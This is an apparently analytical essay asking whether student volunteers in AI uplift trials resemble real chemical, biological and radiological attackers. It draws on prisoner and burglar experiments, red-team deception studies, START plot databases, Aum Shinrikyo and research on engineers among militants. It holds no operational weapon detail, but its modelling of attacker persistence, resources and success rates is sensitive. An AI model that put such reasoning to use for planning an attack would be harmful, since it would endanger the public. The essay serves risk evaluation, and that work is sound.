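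Within these limits, the students persisted well, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average, although the wage and the completion bonus must have helped. In the main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out raises the uplift in cell culture only from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points, and the risk ratio from 1.25 to 1.28. Dropouts and missed sessions therefore can't explain much of any gap between the students and a persistent attacker. There is more uncertainty about what an attacker might do in the evenings or after the eighth week.

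Amazon's participants had more support than a lone attacker would. Each group of roughly 5 to 15 people had a facilitator who checked on their progress, solved technical problems and made sure at the end that every plan was complete. This probably kept some people working who would otherwise have stopped.

In Amazon's study, nobody spent the four hours of the second day revising a plan without the model, so an improvement could be due to the model, the extra time or a night's rest. This uncertainty matters most in chemistry, where the model appeared to improve the operational side of existing plans but not of new ones. However, more time did not always produce a better plan. In the radiological scenario, technical experts estimated that plans written with the model in six hours had an average 28 per cent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 per cent for the revised plans, which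 had taken ten hours. People who started without the model may have patched a weak plan when they should have replaced it, but different participants wrote the two sets of plans, so chance may also have contributed to the difference.

### What longer effort does to uplift

Two invented cases show why the length of a study matters. In the first, a model only makes people faster, raising their chance of finishing in any given week from 2 to 4 per cent. In the second, the model removes a barrier that stops some people for good. It raises the number who could ever finish from 40 in 100 to 70 in 100, and anyone who can finish has a 4 per cent chance each week, with or without the model.

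| Weeks of work | Faster work: success without and with a model | Uplift | Barrier removed: success without and with a model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 15% and 28% | 13 points | 11% and 20% | 8 points |
| 34 | 50% and 75% | 25 points | 30% and 53% | 23 points |
| 104 | 88% and 99% | 11 points | 39% and 69% | 30 points |

When the model only speeds up the work, uplift peaks at about 34 weeks and then shrinks as people without the model catch up. An eight-week trial would find about half the uplift an attacker has after eight months of work, but slightly more than an attacker has after two years. When the model removes a barrier, people without the model never catch up, and the eight-week result is less than a third of the eventual uplift.

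In the Boston trial, people with AI models needed fewer attempts at cell culture and succeeded sooner, which suggests they worked faster. But they were also more likely to start the tasks at all, and Hong and colleagues suggest that those who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. The trial found no significant difference in speed or number of attempts on the other tasks, but successes there were too rare to settle the question. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials.

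Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. A model may stop being useful once it has answered the easier questions. But the harder tasks came later, so the ratings can't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

Models also improve while an attacker works on a long plot, an advantage that a short study misses. The Boston participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of their trial. Someone who spends two years on a plot would gain access to several new generations of models, and might get past a step they had failed at in the first month. If the new models fix mistakes that searching could not have fixed, uplift would grow with time even for an attacker who had made little progress before.

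### Are offenders bolder than students?

Researchers can't recruit active plotters, but economists have given prisoners and students the same choices about risk. *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) compared how the two groups responded to the certainty and the severity of a financial penalty. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a $100 fine costs $10 on average. Doubling either the chance or the fine would raise the average cost to $20, but people who dislike risk should mind the larger fine more than the higher chance, and the reverse should hold for people who enjoy risk.

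The prisoners responded much more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, while the students responded more to severity. The prisoners were no worse than other people at working out what was in their financial interest. The obvious explanation is that the prisoners had a taste for risk, but *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* shows that offenders can also respond more to certainty because they give little weight to the future. Someone who cares mainly about this year has little reason to fear the last years of a long sentence. This second explanation fits prison terms better than fines in an experiment, so it weakens the link between the laboratory result and real crimes but doesn't fully account for the result itself.

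Two later studies found more mixed results. In *Deterrence Works for Criminals* (Khadjavi, 2014), 90 inmates of a German women's prison and 92 female students could take up to 10 "Taler", worth €2, from an anonymous partner. Some participants faced no penalty for taking. The others had a 50 per cent chance of losing what they took and paying a fine that grew with the amount.

Without the penalty, inmates took 4.34 Taler on average and students took 6.53. With it, the averages fell to 3.08 and 3.67. The students stole more in both conditions, but the penalty reduced their thefts by 44 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the inmates. The fall among inmates was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a penalty can't increase theft. Khadjavi concedes that some inmates may have held back because they doubted the promise of anonymity.

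The game also measures risk-taking. A selfish person who cared only about the average payoff would take six Taler when there was a penalty. Taking more means accepting a lower average payoff for a chance at a larger one. The journal version of *Deterrence Works for Criminals* reports significantly more risk-seekers among the inmates than among the students. Even so, 80.77 per cent of inmates were neutral or averse to risk, which matches 42 of the 52 who faced a penalty.

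In the largest comparison, inmates were more risk averse than students. Chen, Cingl and colleagues (2022), in *Inmates' Knowledge, Perceptions, and Preferences*, tested 489 men in 15 Czech prisons and 160 students. Inmates could bet up to five postage stamps, and students could bet tokens of the same value, on an even chance of tripling the bet or losing it. The results are preliminary. Stamps also serve as an unofficial currency in Czech prisons, so the inmates may have been careful because the stakes mattered more to them.

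These experiments are weak support for the idea that attackers take more risks than students. They suggest that only a minority of offenders seek risk. They also can't show whether willingness to take risks changes the effect of access to an AI model, because none of the participants had a model to use.

Willingness to take risks could change how much a model helps an attacker in at least two ways. A bold person might act on a model's advice without checking it, which saves time when the advice is right and wastes materials when it is wrong. A cautious attacker might not ask the model at all, for fear that the company keeps records or alerts the police. If attackers resemble Block and Gerety's prisoners, even a modest increase in the chance of detection might deter them more than a longer sentence would. If that fear kept attackers from using the model, results from volunteers would overstate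 the uplift.

Research on burglars gives some support to the idea that being watched deters offenders. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2021) had 181 jailed burglars and 172 university students look for a target in a virtual neighbourhood, and found that the presence of residents deterred the burglars. But a record of a conversation with an AI is much less visible than a neighbour, and people may forget it exists.

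### Caught offenders are also a convenience sample

Prisoners are easier to find than active criminals, though harder to find than students. They are closer to attackers than students are in that they have broken the law, but most committed ordinary crimes and all of them were caught. If reckless people are caught more often, a prison sample will exaggerate how much risk offenders accept. Prison may also change people. Chen and colleagues found that inmates rated the chances of arrest and imprisonment higher than students did, as one would expect of people who had experienced both.

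The stakes, such as phone credit or stamps, are also far smaller than the risk of life in prison, and someone who is careful with small sums may still take an enormous risk for a cause. Students and prisoners also differ in age, schooling and income, so it is hard to attribute a gap between them to criminality.

### Skill that comes from practice

Some offenders outperform students at their own kind of crime. *Psychologists study burglars' expertise* (Jarrett, 2015) describes an experiment in which Claire Nee's team asked six former burglars and six male postgraduates to rob a furnished house. Each of the burglars had committed hundreds of burglaries. All the burglars entered from the rear, and all the students entered from the front. The burglars took fewer items, but their average haul was worth nearly £1,000 more. The students missed valuable things in plain sight, such as leather jackets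 in the hallway.

A sample of six is tiny, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) compared 56 jailed burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 non-offenders in a virtual neighbourhood. The burglars inspected the area more thoroughly, spent more time where the valuable goods were and walked less while they were there.

If a willingness to break the law produced the burglars' skill, the 50 other offenders should have behaved like them, but the burglars stood out from both other groups. Their advantage therefore seems to come from practice at burglary. Hardly anyone has comparable practice with chemical or biological weapons, so someone making a first attempt may behave more like the postgraduates than the burglars. This means student volunteers' lack of criminal experience may be a smaller problem for CBRN studies than for studies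 of theft or fraud.

Experience could matter more for the surrounding tasks. A smuggler may know how to cross a border unnoticed, and a fraudster may know how to buy things under a false name. They would need less advice on those parts of a plot than a student would, and might gain less from a model. None of the burglary experiments gave anyone a chatbot, so they can't show whether experienced offenders gain less.

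### Professionals under deception

Cybersecurity researchers can legally recruit professional red teamers, skilled attackers who break into computer networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues argue in *The Tularosa Study* that students lack the experience and mindset of sophisticated attackers, and that red teamers are the closest group available for testing. They recruited more than 130 red teamers.

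The red teamers spent two days attacking a simulated network of 50 machines. For some red teamers, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked like real machines but could not be broken into. They told some red teamers in advance that the network might contain deceptive defences, whether or not it did. The researchers recorded the red teamers' actions and asked them how confused, frustrated and doubtful of themselves they felt.

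*Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a dissertation that used the study's network traffic, found more evidence that decoys work better against people who know about the deception, and suggests that the effect lasts. This is a little surprising, because a warning should help people avoid decoys. One possible reason is that people who expect decoys also begin to doubt the real machines.

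These results show that professional skill doesn't keep an attacker from having doubts, but they can't show how long attackers would persist, because the study lasted a fixed two days. Six people who declined the psychological and physiological tests wrote longer reports so that they would spend as much time as everyone else. A criminal who suspected a trap could switch targets or come back a month later.

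Suspicion might also affect how attackers use AI. Volunteers in an uplift study get the model from the researchers and have no reason to think its answers are deliberately false. An attacker who suspects a company of feeding false answers to dangerous users may distrust correct advice and waste time checking it. If suspicion affects chatbot users as it seems to affect red teamers, such an attacker would gain less from the model than a volunteer does.

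### What holds real plotters back

Apart from any difference in persistence, volunteers work in far better conditions than an attacker does. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn that their results do not show whether participants could establish a working laboratory by themselves. An attacker would probably succeed less often, both with and without a model. Whether uplift would also be lower depends on which obstacles the attacker faces.

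A study that gives volunteers free materials can understate how much a model helps an attacker with little money, because volunteers without the model can make up for poor advice by trying again. Suppose a model raises the chance of success in each attempt from 10 to 20 per cent. A volunteer who makes 20 attempts would succeed 88 per cent of the time without the model and 99 per cent with it, an uplift of 11 points. An attacker who can afford only five attempts would go from 41 to 67 per cent, an uplift of 26 points. But the uplift would be only 10 points for an attacker who can afford a single attempt.

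The risk of discovery has a similar effect, because it gives even a patient plotter a deadline. If s is the chance of finishing in any week and d is the chance that an arrest or a betrayal ends the plot in a week without success, then:

Chance of ever succeeding = s ÷ (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

In the earlier example, the model raises the weekly chance of success from 2 to 4 per cent. With no risk of discovery and unlimited time, everyone eventually succeeds and the uplift disappears. If the weekly chance of discovery is 3 per cent, people succeed 40 per cent of the time without the model and 58 per cent with it, so an uplift of 18 points remains even with unlimited time.

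Attackers also spend time on secrecy that volunteers can spend on the task. If hiding the work halved both weekly chances of success, the rates would fall to 25 and 40 per cent, but the uplift would still be 15 points. Poor working conditions can therefore make attackers much less capable than volunteers without making a model much less useful to them.

Quarrels are harder to represent in a study. Offenders don't seem to be unusually bad at cooperating, at least for small stakes. In *Prisoners and their dilemma*, Khadjavi and Lange (2013) used the same German prison sessions to test a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When the players chose at the same time, 56 per cent of the inmates cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of the students, according to the news site ZME Science. When one player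 moved first, 63 per cent of the students who did so cooperated, while the inmates' rate did not rise. Inmates and students behaved identically when they moved second.

However, the Czech inmates trusted other people less than students did, and a conspiracy requires more trust than a game played for coffee and phone credit. Each accomplice may leave, argue or go to the police. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the risk of exposure is 27 per cent with three accomplices and 19 per cent with two. A model that could replace one specialist would lower that risk even if it added nothing to the group's technical ability. Uplift studies do not measure this benefit, because participants work either alone, as in Boston, or in teams whose size the researchers fixed, as at RAND.

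The effect of fear is less clear. A frightened person may overlook a model's mistakes, or may benefit more than a calm one from having each step laid out. The Boston participants reported similar levels of frustration and effort with and without models, so the models do not seem to have made the work feel easier. But their frustration came from failed experiments in a safe laboratory, and none of them had to worry about being caught.

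## Who has actually sought chemical, biological or radiological weapons?

Most people known to have pursued these weapons seem to have had little skill in chemistry or biology, and most of those who acted alone were criminals without an ideology. The largest organised efforts, by contrast, involved graduates, money and years of work. A student volunteer's education is closer to that of a typical lone actor than to that of the specialists in a group such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

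### Records of plots and plotters

Much of the evidence comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". A proto-plot can be as little as a laptop containing information about dangerous pathogens, with no other sign of a plan. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) described 517 events between 1990 and 2017.

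START has since extended and renamed the database. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. About 77 per cent of the events involved chemicals, 22 per cent biological agents and 10 per cent radiological material. Some events fall into more than one category.

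A separate START database lists 541 people who used or tried to use such weapons for ideological or criminal reasons between 1932 and 2024. START relied on public sources such as newspaper reports and included only people those sources identified. It could not establish the education level of most of them.

| Highest level of education | People |
| --- | --- |
| Less than high school | 5 |
| High school | 38 |
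| Some undergraduate education | 51 |
| Some postgraduate education | 54 |
| Unknown | 393 |

Of the 148 people whose education START could establish, 105 (71 per cent) had at least some university education. This would make attackers look rather like the participants in uplift studies, but the education of the other 393 is unknown. The share for the whole group could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if none of those 393 had been to university, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. The true figure is probably below 71 per cent, because a newspaper is more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he has no degree.

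A degree does not necessarily provide relevant skills. Among people with known backgrounds, the most common field was medicine (including pharmacology), though degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent. Binder concludes that these actors generally lacked significant skill or experience in chemistry or biology.

Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel used an earlier version of these records to compare extremists who pursued chemical or biological weapons with other violent extremists in the United States. According to Maryland Today, extremists who were older, jobless or students were more likely to pursue such weapons. The researchers found no evidence that education made a difference.

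The finding about students does little to support using student volunteers. Everyone in the comparison was already an extremist, so the result only concerns which extremists choose unusual weapons. One possible reason for it is that students and jobless people have more free time. The lack of a difference by education is also weak evidence if the researchers' records had as many gaps as START's do now.

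### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. The cult also made chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 12 people and injured more than 1,000.

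Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were highly educated. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists leading members who had studied physics, organic chemistry, architecture, artificial intelligence, law and medicine. It gives the ages of nine, which ranged from 25 to 48 with a median of 34. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. He reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

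Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then did doctoral work in virology. But Bleek points out that Endo was not a microbiologist and lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria.

Money did not limit the cult, which spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and, by Japanese officials' estimate, had about $1 billion in assets. The fictional lone actor in Amazon's study had only $7,500.

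The cult was also persistent. It began pursuing biological weapons seriously after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. It closed its facilities that autumn, expecting a police raid, but started again in 1992. Between 1990 and 1995 it attempted six biological and 12 chemical attacks. None of the biological attacks is known to have harmed anyone.

Both programmes had the same leader, money and commitment, but only the chemical one killed people. This suggests that motive and money were not enough to make the biological programme work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, attributed the difference to practical skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he argued that biology requires "a hands-on feel", whereas people with suitable training in chemistry can work from written instructions.

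*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Endo declined to take part, so most of the account of why his programme failed comes from other people, more than a decade after the events. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, thinks the failure was due as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more careful group with the same training might have done better.

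If Danzig is right, degrees are a poor guide to which volunteers resemble an attacker. Amazon's upper limit on education would have excluded Endo from its biological scenario. But he seems to have lacked some of the practical experience that students in the Boston trial also lacked, as they could have no more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Students may therefore resemble him more in laboratory work than in a written exercise, where his years of scientific training would help him judge a model's answers.

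Aum also divided the work among people who knew very different amounts about its purpose. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out crimes, including the attacks. Aum's ministry of science and technology had more than 300 members, and the cult recruited less educated people to build its factories. Bleek believes ordinary members who worked in the weapons facilities often did not know what they were helping to make.

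A volunteer can be a good stand-in for an unwitting helper in a weapons program, since neither needs a violent motive to do careful technical work. But the helper does not choose the project and may have no reason to ask a model about anything beyond the immediate job. A study of individuals can't show how much a model would help the leaders who plan and divide the work.

The inner circle's willingness to kill developed over several years. In late 1988 the cult secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had accidentally drowned. The following year its members killed a man who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. Each crime seems to have made the next easier and quitting harder for anyone involved.

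### Cults with smaller aims and armies without a state

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Hundreds of people fell ill and nobody died, but the group did not win the election. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services helped lead the plot. The group had less training than Aum's leaders, but its aim was also more modest. A study that counted only mass killing as success would have treated the poisoning as a failure, even though the group succeeded in making people ill.

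Armed groups that hold territory are a different kind of actor. Binder identifies three main surges in attacks: by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's database (43 per cent) took place during an active insurgency.

Insurgents often have more money than terrorist groups and a safer place to work. They have mostly wanted chemical weapons, and their interest in biological ones has usually been exploratory. Neither a student working alone for six hours nor one working for eight weeks is a convincing substitute for an insurgent group. RAND's teams of three were closer to one in how they divided the work, but they had far fewer resources.

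The Islamic State also directed plots abroad. In 2017, a controller in Syria directed a cell in Sydney that planned a chemical attack, dropped the idea, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to planning a chemical attack before the authorities stopped it. These plotters already had an adviser, unlike a control group in an uplift study that has only a search engine. A model might therefore add less for a cell with an experienced controller than for a volunteer, although it could still help if the controller knew little about the weapon.

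The Sydney cell was not unusual in changing weapons. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of them (37.5 per cent) the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. In one, a British couple planned a poisoning in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers also considered CBRN weapons and dropped the idea before anyone noticed.

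Because researchers choose the weapon or laboratory task, participants in uplift studies can't switch to another. The studies therefore can't show whether a model would encourage plotters to continue with a plan they would otherwise have abandoned, or persuade them that it was too difficult.

### People who acted alone

Of the 541 people in START's database, 184 acted alone. Of those 184, 136 (74 per cent) had criminal motives, 12 were right-wing extremists, 11 were Islamists, and 21 had unknown motives. Lone actors with an ideology, whom Amazon's study used for three of its four scenarios, are a minority in these records.

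START has also begun a database of criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. The 71 events recorded so far caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, and individuals carried out 87 per cent of them. Many of the perpetrators attacked the public to punish an employer or a business rival. Some caused large numbers of casualties unintentionally, through ignorance or indifference.

In the longer record of individuals, 12 people acting alone each killed at least five others, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not. This is a serious problem for the assumption behind Gupta and colleagues' minimum level of coursework, that people without technical education pose little added risk.

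However, these deaths do not show that an untrained person could carry out difficult biological work. Most of START's records involve chemicals, and some poisonings need little expertise. In START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, the researcher Lauren Pinson said that lone actors and small cells "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, for example, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek found no evidence that he had obtained the agent he wrote about or could have produced it.

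The main exception is the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and senators in 2001, which killed five people and made 17 ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and suggested that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

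The FBI's suspect had decades of training and a well-equipped workplace. If he was the attacker, a student would be a very poor stand-in for him, and a model might have given him little help with the technical work. If he wasn't, the attacker's education, resources and motive are unknown. Either way, one case can't establish what a typical biological attacker is like.

Many people have the relevant expertise, but hardly any of them become attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, and that the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. People who want to carry out such attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to succeed.

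This supports the emphasis on novices in several companies' safety frameworks. If a model could supply the missing expertise, the number of people with both the motive and the ability might grow quickly. But almost all the people in the historical cases had no such model, so the cases are better evidence of who has wanted these weapons than of what those people could do with AI.

### How often have plots led to attacks?

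Gupta and colleagues used the POICN database to count how often plotters went on to use a weapon. They included only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, which excluded the vaguest proto-plots and people who seemed to want a weapon only to make threats.

| Type of plot | Plots | Led to use | Caused 100 or more casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
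| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Chemical plotters were about twice as likely as biological plotters to reach the point of using a weapon, and only chemical attacks caused mass casualties. Later data show a similar contrast, with 52 per cent of chemical events and 21 per cent of biological events up to 2024 being attacks or attempted attacks, by a rough calculation from the figures in Binder. Both percentages are a little lower than in the earlier data, probably in part because they include vaguer plots.

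The percentages are not an attacker's chance of success, and some rest on very few cases. Three uses in 42 radiological plots are consistent with a true rate of 1.5 to 19.5 per cent, even if we treat each plot as independent. Finding no mass-casualty attacks in 89 biological plots is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and finding none in 42 radiological plots is consistent with a rate of up to about 7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest 2 per cent as a reasonable upper bound for radiological attacks, which is too low to allow for chance.

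POICN lists no biological attacks with at least 100 casualties, but it begins in 1990. It therefore leaves out the 1984 Oregon poisoning, which made hundreds of people ill.

Many plots are also missing because nobody discovered them. All 22 anti-abortion events in START's current database are attacks. Other people with this motive probably planned attacks and then gave up, without their plots being recorded. A single group in 1998 accounts for 22 of the database's 24 events from China.

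Undetected plots would usually make the rate of use look too high, since an attack is easier to notice than an abandoned idea. Of the known chemical plots, 173 did not lead to use. If another 173 like them had been missed, the rate would fall from 55 to 38 per cent.

But attacks can also go unnoticed. Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In Oregon, investigators took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. If Aum had stopped before 1995, its biological attacks might never have been recorded in any database.

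The average also depends on the mix of plotters. Attacks make up 2 of the 22 right-wing events in START's database, 70 of the 199 Islamist events and 27 of the 44 events involving cults. A change in that mix could therefore raise or lower the average even if no group's capability changed. For the same reason, it is risky to apply an average uplift measured in students to attackers.

Police work also affects the share of plots that end in the use of a weapon. A plot counts as ending without use both when police arrest a competent plotter and when an incompetent one can't finish. Volunteers in a laboratory face only the technical difficulty, so their success rate doesn't measure the same thing as the historical rate.

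Past rates may not hold in the future because technology has changed. Nearly all the plots Gupta and colleagues counted took place before chatbots could give useful technical help. There are also few recent cases. The last year with more than ten ideologically motivated events was 2017, and every attack START has recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

With so few events, any effect of AI would be slow to appear in the historical record. If AI doubled the share of biological plots that led to use, from 26 to 52 per cent, researchers would need about 24 more plots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At the average rate in Gupta and colleagues' data, that many plots would take about seven years to accumulate. Seeing no change in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

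### Using historical rates to judge a model

Gupta and colleagues used the historical rates from real plots to set thresholds for the plans that their participants wrote with Amazon's model. Experts then estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties. For chemical plans, the technical experts' estimates averaged 11 per cent for both outcomes, which was far below the 55 per cent threshold for delivery but well above the 3 per cent threshold for mass casualties.

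Together, these estimates imply that almost every chemical attack that reached its target would cause mass casualties. In the historical record, only 11 of 214 chemical attacks (about 5 per cent) did so. The experts may have been too pessimistic, but a difference in aims could also explain the gap. Participants had to plan for at least 100 casualties at a large public event, whereas many real attackers may have wanted to hurt fewer people or been unable to hurt so many.

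The comparison also can't measure uplift, because it covers the quality of the plans, not how much the model improved them. Plans written without the model might have crossed the same threshold. Where past attackers have rarely succeeded, the threshold is low, so plans written with a model's help can cross it more easily. The study's separate comparison with unaided plans is better evidence of what the model added.

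### Attackers and participants side by side

The table compares several kinds of attacker with participants in the two largest studies. Public records rarely give a lone actor's budget or preparation time, two of the traits that matter most in deciding how long a study should last and what it should provide.

| Person or group | Education | Role | Motive | Money | Duration | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
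| Aum's inner circle | Many had degrees, including in science and medicine | Leaders and specialists with hundreds of helpers | Apocalyptic belief | About $1 billion in assets | 1990 to 1995, with a break | No known harm from biological attacks; at least 12 deaths in the subway attack |
| Islamic State's Sydney cell | Unknown | Small cell with a controller in Syria | Islamist | Unknown | Unknown | Authorities stopped the plot |
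| Sender of the 2001 letters, if the FBI was right | Doctorate in microbiology | Insider acting alone | Support for a vaccine programme | Access to an employer's laboratory | Preparation time unknown | 5 deaths and 17 people ill |
| Typical lone actor in START's records | Usually unknown; little sign of relevant skill | Works alone | Usually criminal | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | From abandoned plots to several deaths |
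| Boston trial participant | Usually an undergraduate | Works alone under supervision | Hourly wage and a completion bonus | Free laboratory and materials | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | About 6% completed the core tasks |
| Amazon study participant | Limited coursework in the field | Plays a fictional attacker, with a facilitator | Comes from a persona | Fictional $7,500, or $75,000 for nuclear smuggling | 6 hours, or 10 over two days | Written plan |

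Students most closely resemble the novice lone actor, someone with a basic technical background who works without a team. OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's lower one describe roughly this person. The two groups are alike mainly in education and in working alone, but they differ in motive, secrecy and working conditions. The students in these studies are also probably younger than most attackers.

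Even within this class, some kinds of people are missing from the studies. At least 43 of the people in START's records never went to university. A sample of only undergraduates can't show how much a model would help a 45-year-old with a grudge and no science training. Older adults without degrees would be harder to recruit than students, but researchers could find them, and most could lawfully take part.

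Students are a poor match for Aum's specialists. Graduate scientists working outside their field would be closer to Endo, and testing them could show whether a model makes up for a lack of practical experience.

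## Why are engineers overrepresented among some terrorists, and what follows for sampling?

Engineers are far more common among violent Islamists than among male students from the same countries. The most likely reasons are blocked careers and a preference for order. There is little evidence that groups recruited engineers to build weapons. The pattern is relevant to who joins a violent group, but it is a poor reason to recruit mostly engineers for a biology study.

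### Counting degrees

Most of the evidence comes from a 2009 article by two social scientists, Gambetta and Hertog, and their book *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). They collected names and life histories from academic books, government documents and websites. Sakurai (桜井), in *書評：Engineers of Jihad*, a Japanese review of the book, describes the main sample as 497 men of 35 nationalities from groups as different as Hamas and al-Qaeda. None of them grew up in the West. A review by Cherif (2016) describes a second sample of 344 radicals born or raised in Western countries.

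The table shows how much the researchers could find out about the men in the main sample.

| | 2009 article | 2016 book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the sample | 404 | 497 |
| Level of education known | 284 | 335 |
| Some higher education | 196 | 231 |
| Subject known | 178 | 207 |
| Engineers | 78 | 93 |
| Engineers as a share of known subjects | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| Engineers as a share of the whole sample | 19.3% | 18.7% |

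Islamic studies was the next most common subject in the book's sample, with 38 people, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Engineers of Jihad* (2016).

How overrepresented engineers are depends on the comparison. They made up about 19 per cent of all members in the 2009 sample and 2.1 per cent of working men in the same countries, a ratio of about nine (including Singapore raises the share of working men to 3.5 per cent). *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, in Maclean's, reports a ratio of 14 for the book. But graduates of all kinds were common in these groups, so part of the gap is not specific to engineering. A fairer comparison is with male students in the members' home countries, 18 per cent of whom studied engineering. Among members whose subject is known, the share was 43.8 per cent, which is 2.4 times as high, and the odds of being an engineer were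 about 3.5 times as high.

### Could missing records explain it?

The 2009 article has no information on the education of 120 of the 404 men, or on what another 18 with some higher education studied. It accepts that low-ranking members with little schooling may be missing from the public record, but says there is no reason for the record to favour one subject over another. This seems too confident, because a journalist who learns that a bomber studied engineering has an obvious reason to mention it.

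Suppose, as a worst case, that all 120 men had been to university, and that neither they nor the other 18 had studied engineering. Engineers would still make up 78 of 316 graduates, or 24.7 per cent, which is above 18 per cent. Gaps in these men's records could therefore exaggerate the pattern but could not have created it. The calculation can't correct for members whom no author or official ever wrote about.

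The gaps in the data are much larger in the Western sample. The 2009 version had 265 people from 36 plots, and the researchers could establish the education of only 54. Of these, 33 had attended university. The researchers knew what 22 of them had studied, and 13 of those 22 (59 per cent) were engineers. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 77 per cent.

The researchers suspect that most of the people with no recorded education had not been to university, because press coverage of these plots was intense and the 38 others whose occupation they could trace all had non-professional jobs. If they are right, only about an eighth of the Western plotters had any higher education, so an all-student sample would be much better educated than the people it represents.

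### Blocked careers

Engineering has high entry requirements and high prestige in much of the Middle East. Governments there expanded technical faculties and promised graduates a leading role in development, but many economies could not employ them, especially after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. Ambitious graduates who had earned good careers but couldn't get them may have been unusually receptive to radical groups. Social scientists call this relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one had reason to expect.

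Saudi Arabia provides a useful test because its engineers had good job prospects. The 2009 article combined two sets of records and found only two engineers among the 20 Saudi militants whose field of study is known. If the true share had been 44 per cent, as in the whole sample, a result that low would occur by chance about once in 800 samples of that size. Among the 25 people directly involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, seven of the ten non-Saudis were engineers, compared with one of the 15 Saudis.

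Blocked careers can't be the whole explanation, because they should have radicalised doctors too. Medicine was as prestigious as engineering and about as hard to enter. Yet the 2009 sample contains only 23 people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or science, compared with 78 engineers. In non-violent Islamist movements in eight countries, those other degrees were often at least as common as engineering degrees. Engineers are also overrepresented among the Western plotters, who had not lived through the same economic failures.

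### A preference for order

Gambetta and Hertog therefore add a second cause, a mindset they believe is more common among engineers. *Insight Turkey*'s review of *Engineers of Jihad* lists the traits the book proposes: a tendency to feel disgust, a need for closure (wanting definite answers and disliking ambiguity) and a sharp distinction between one's own group and outsiders. Hertog told *Maclean's* that they accepted a personality-based explanation "very reluctantly".

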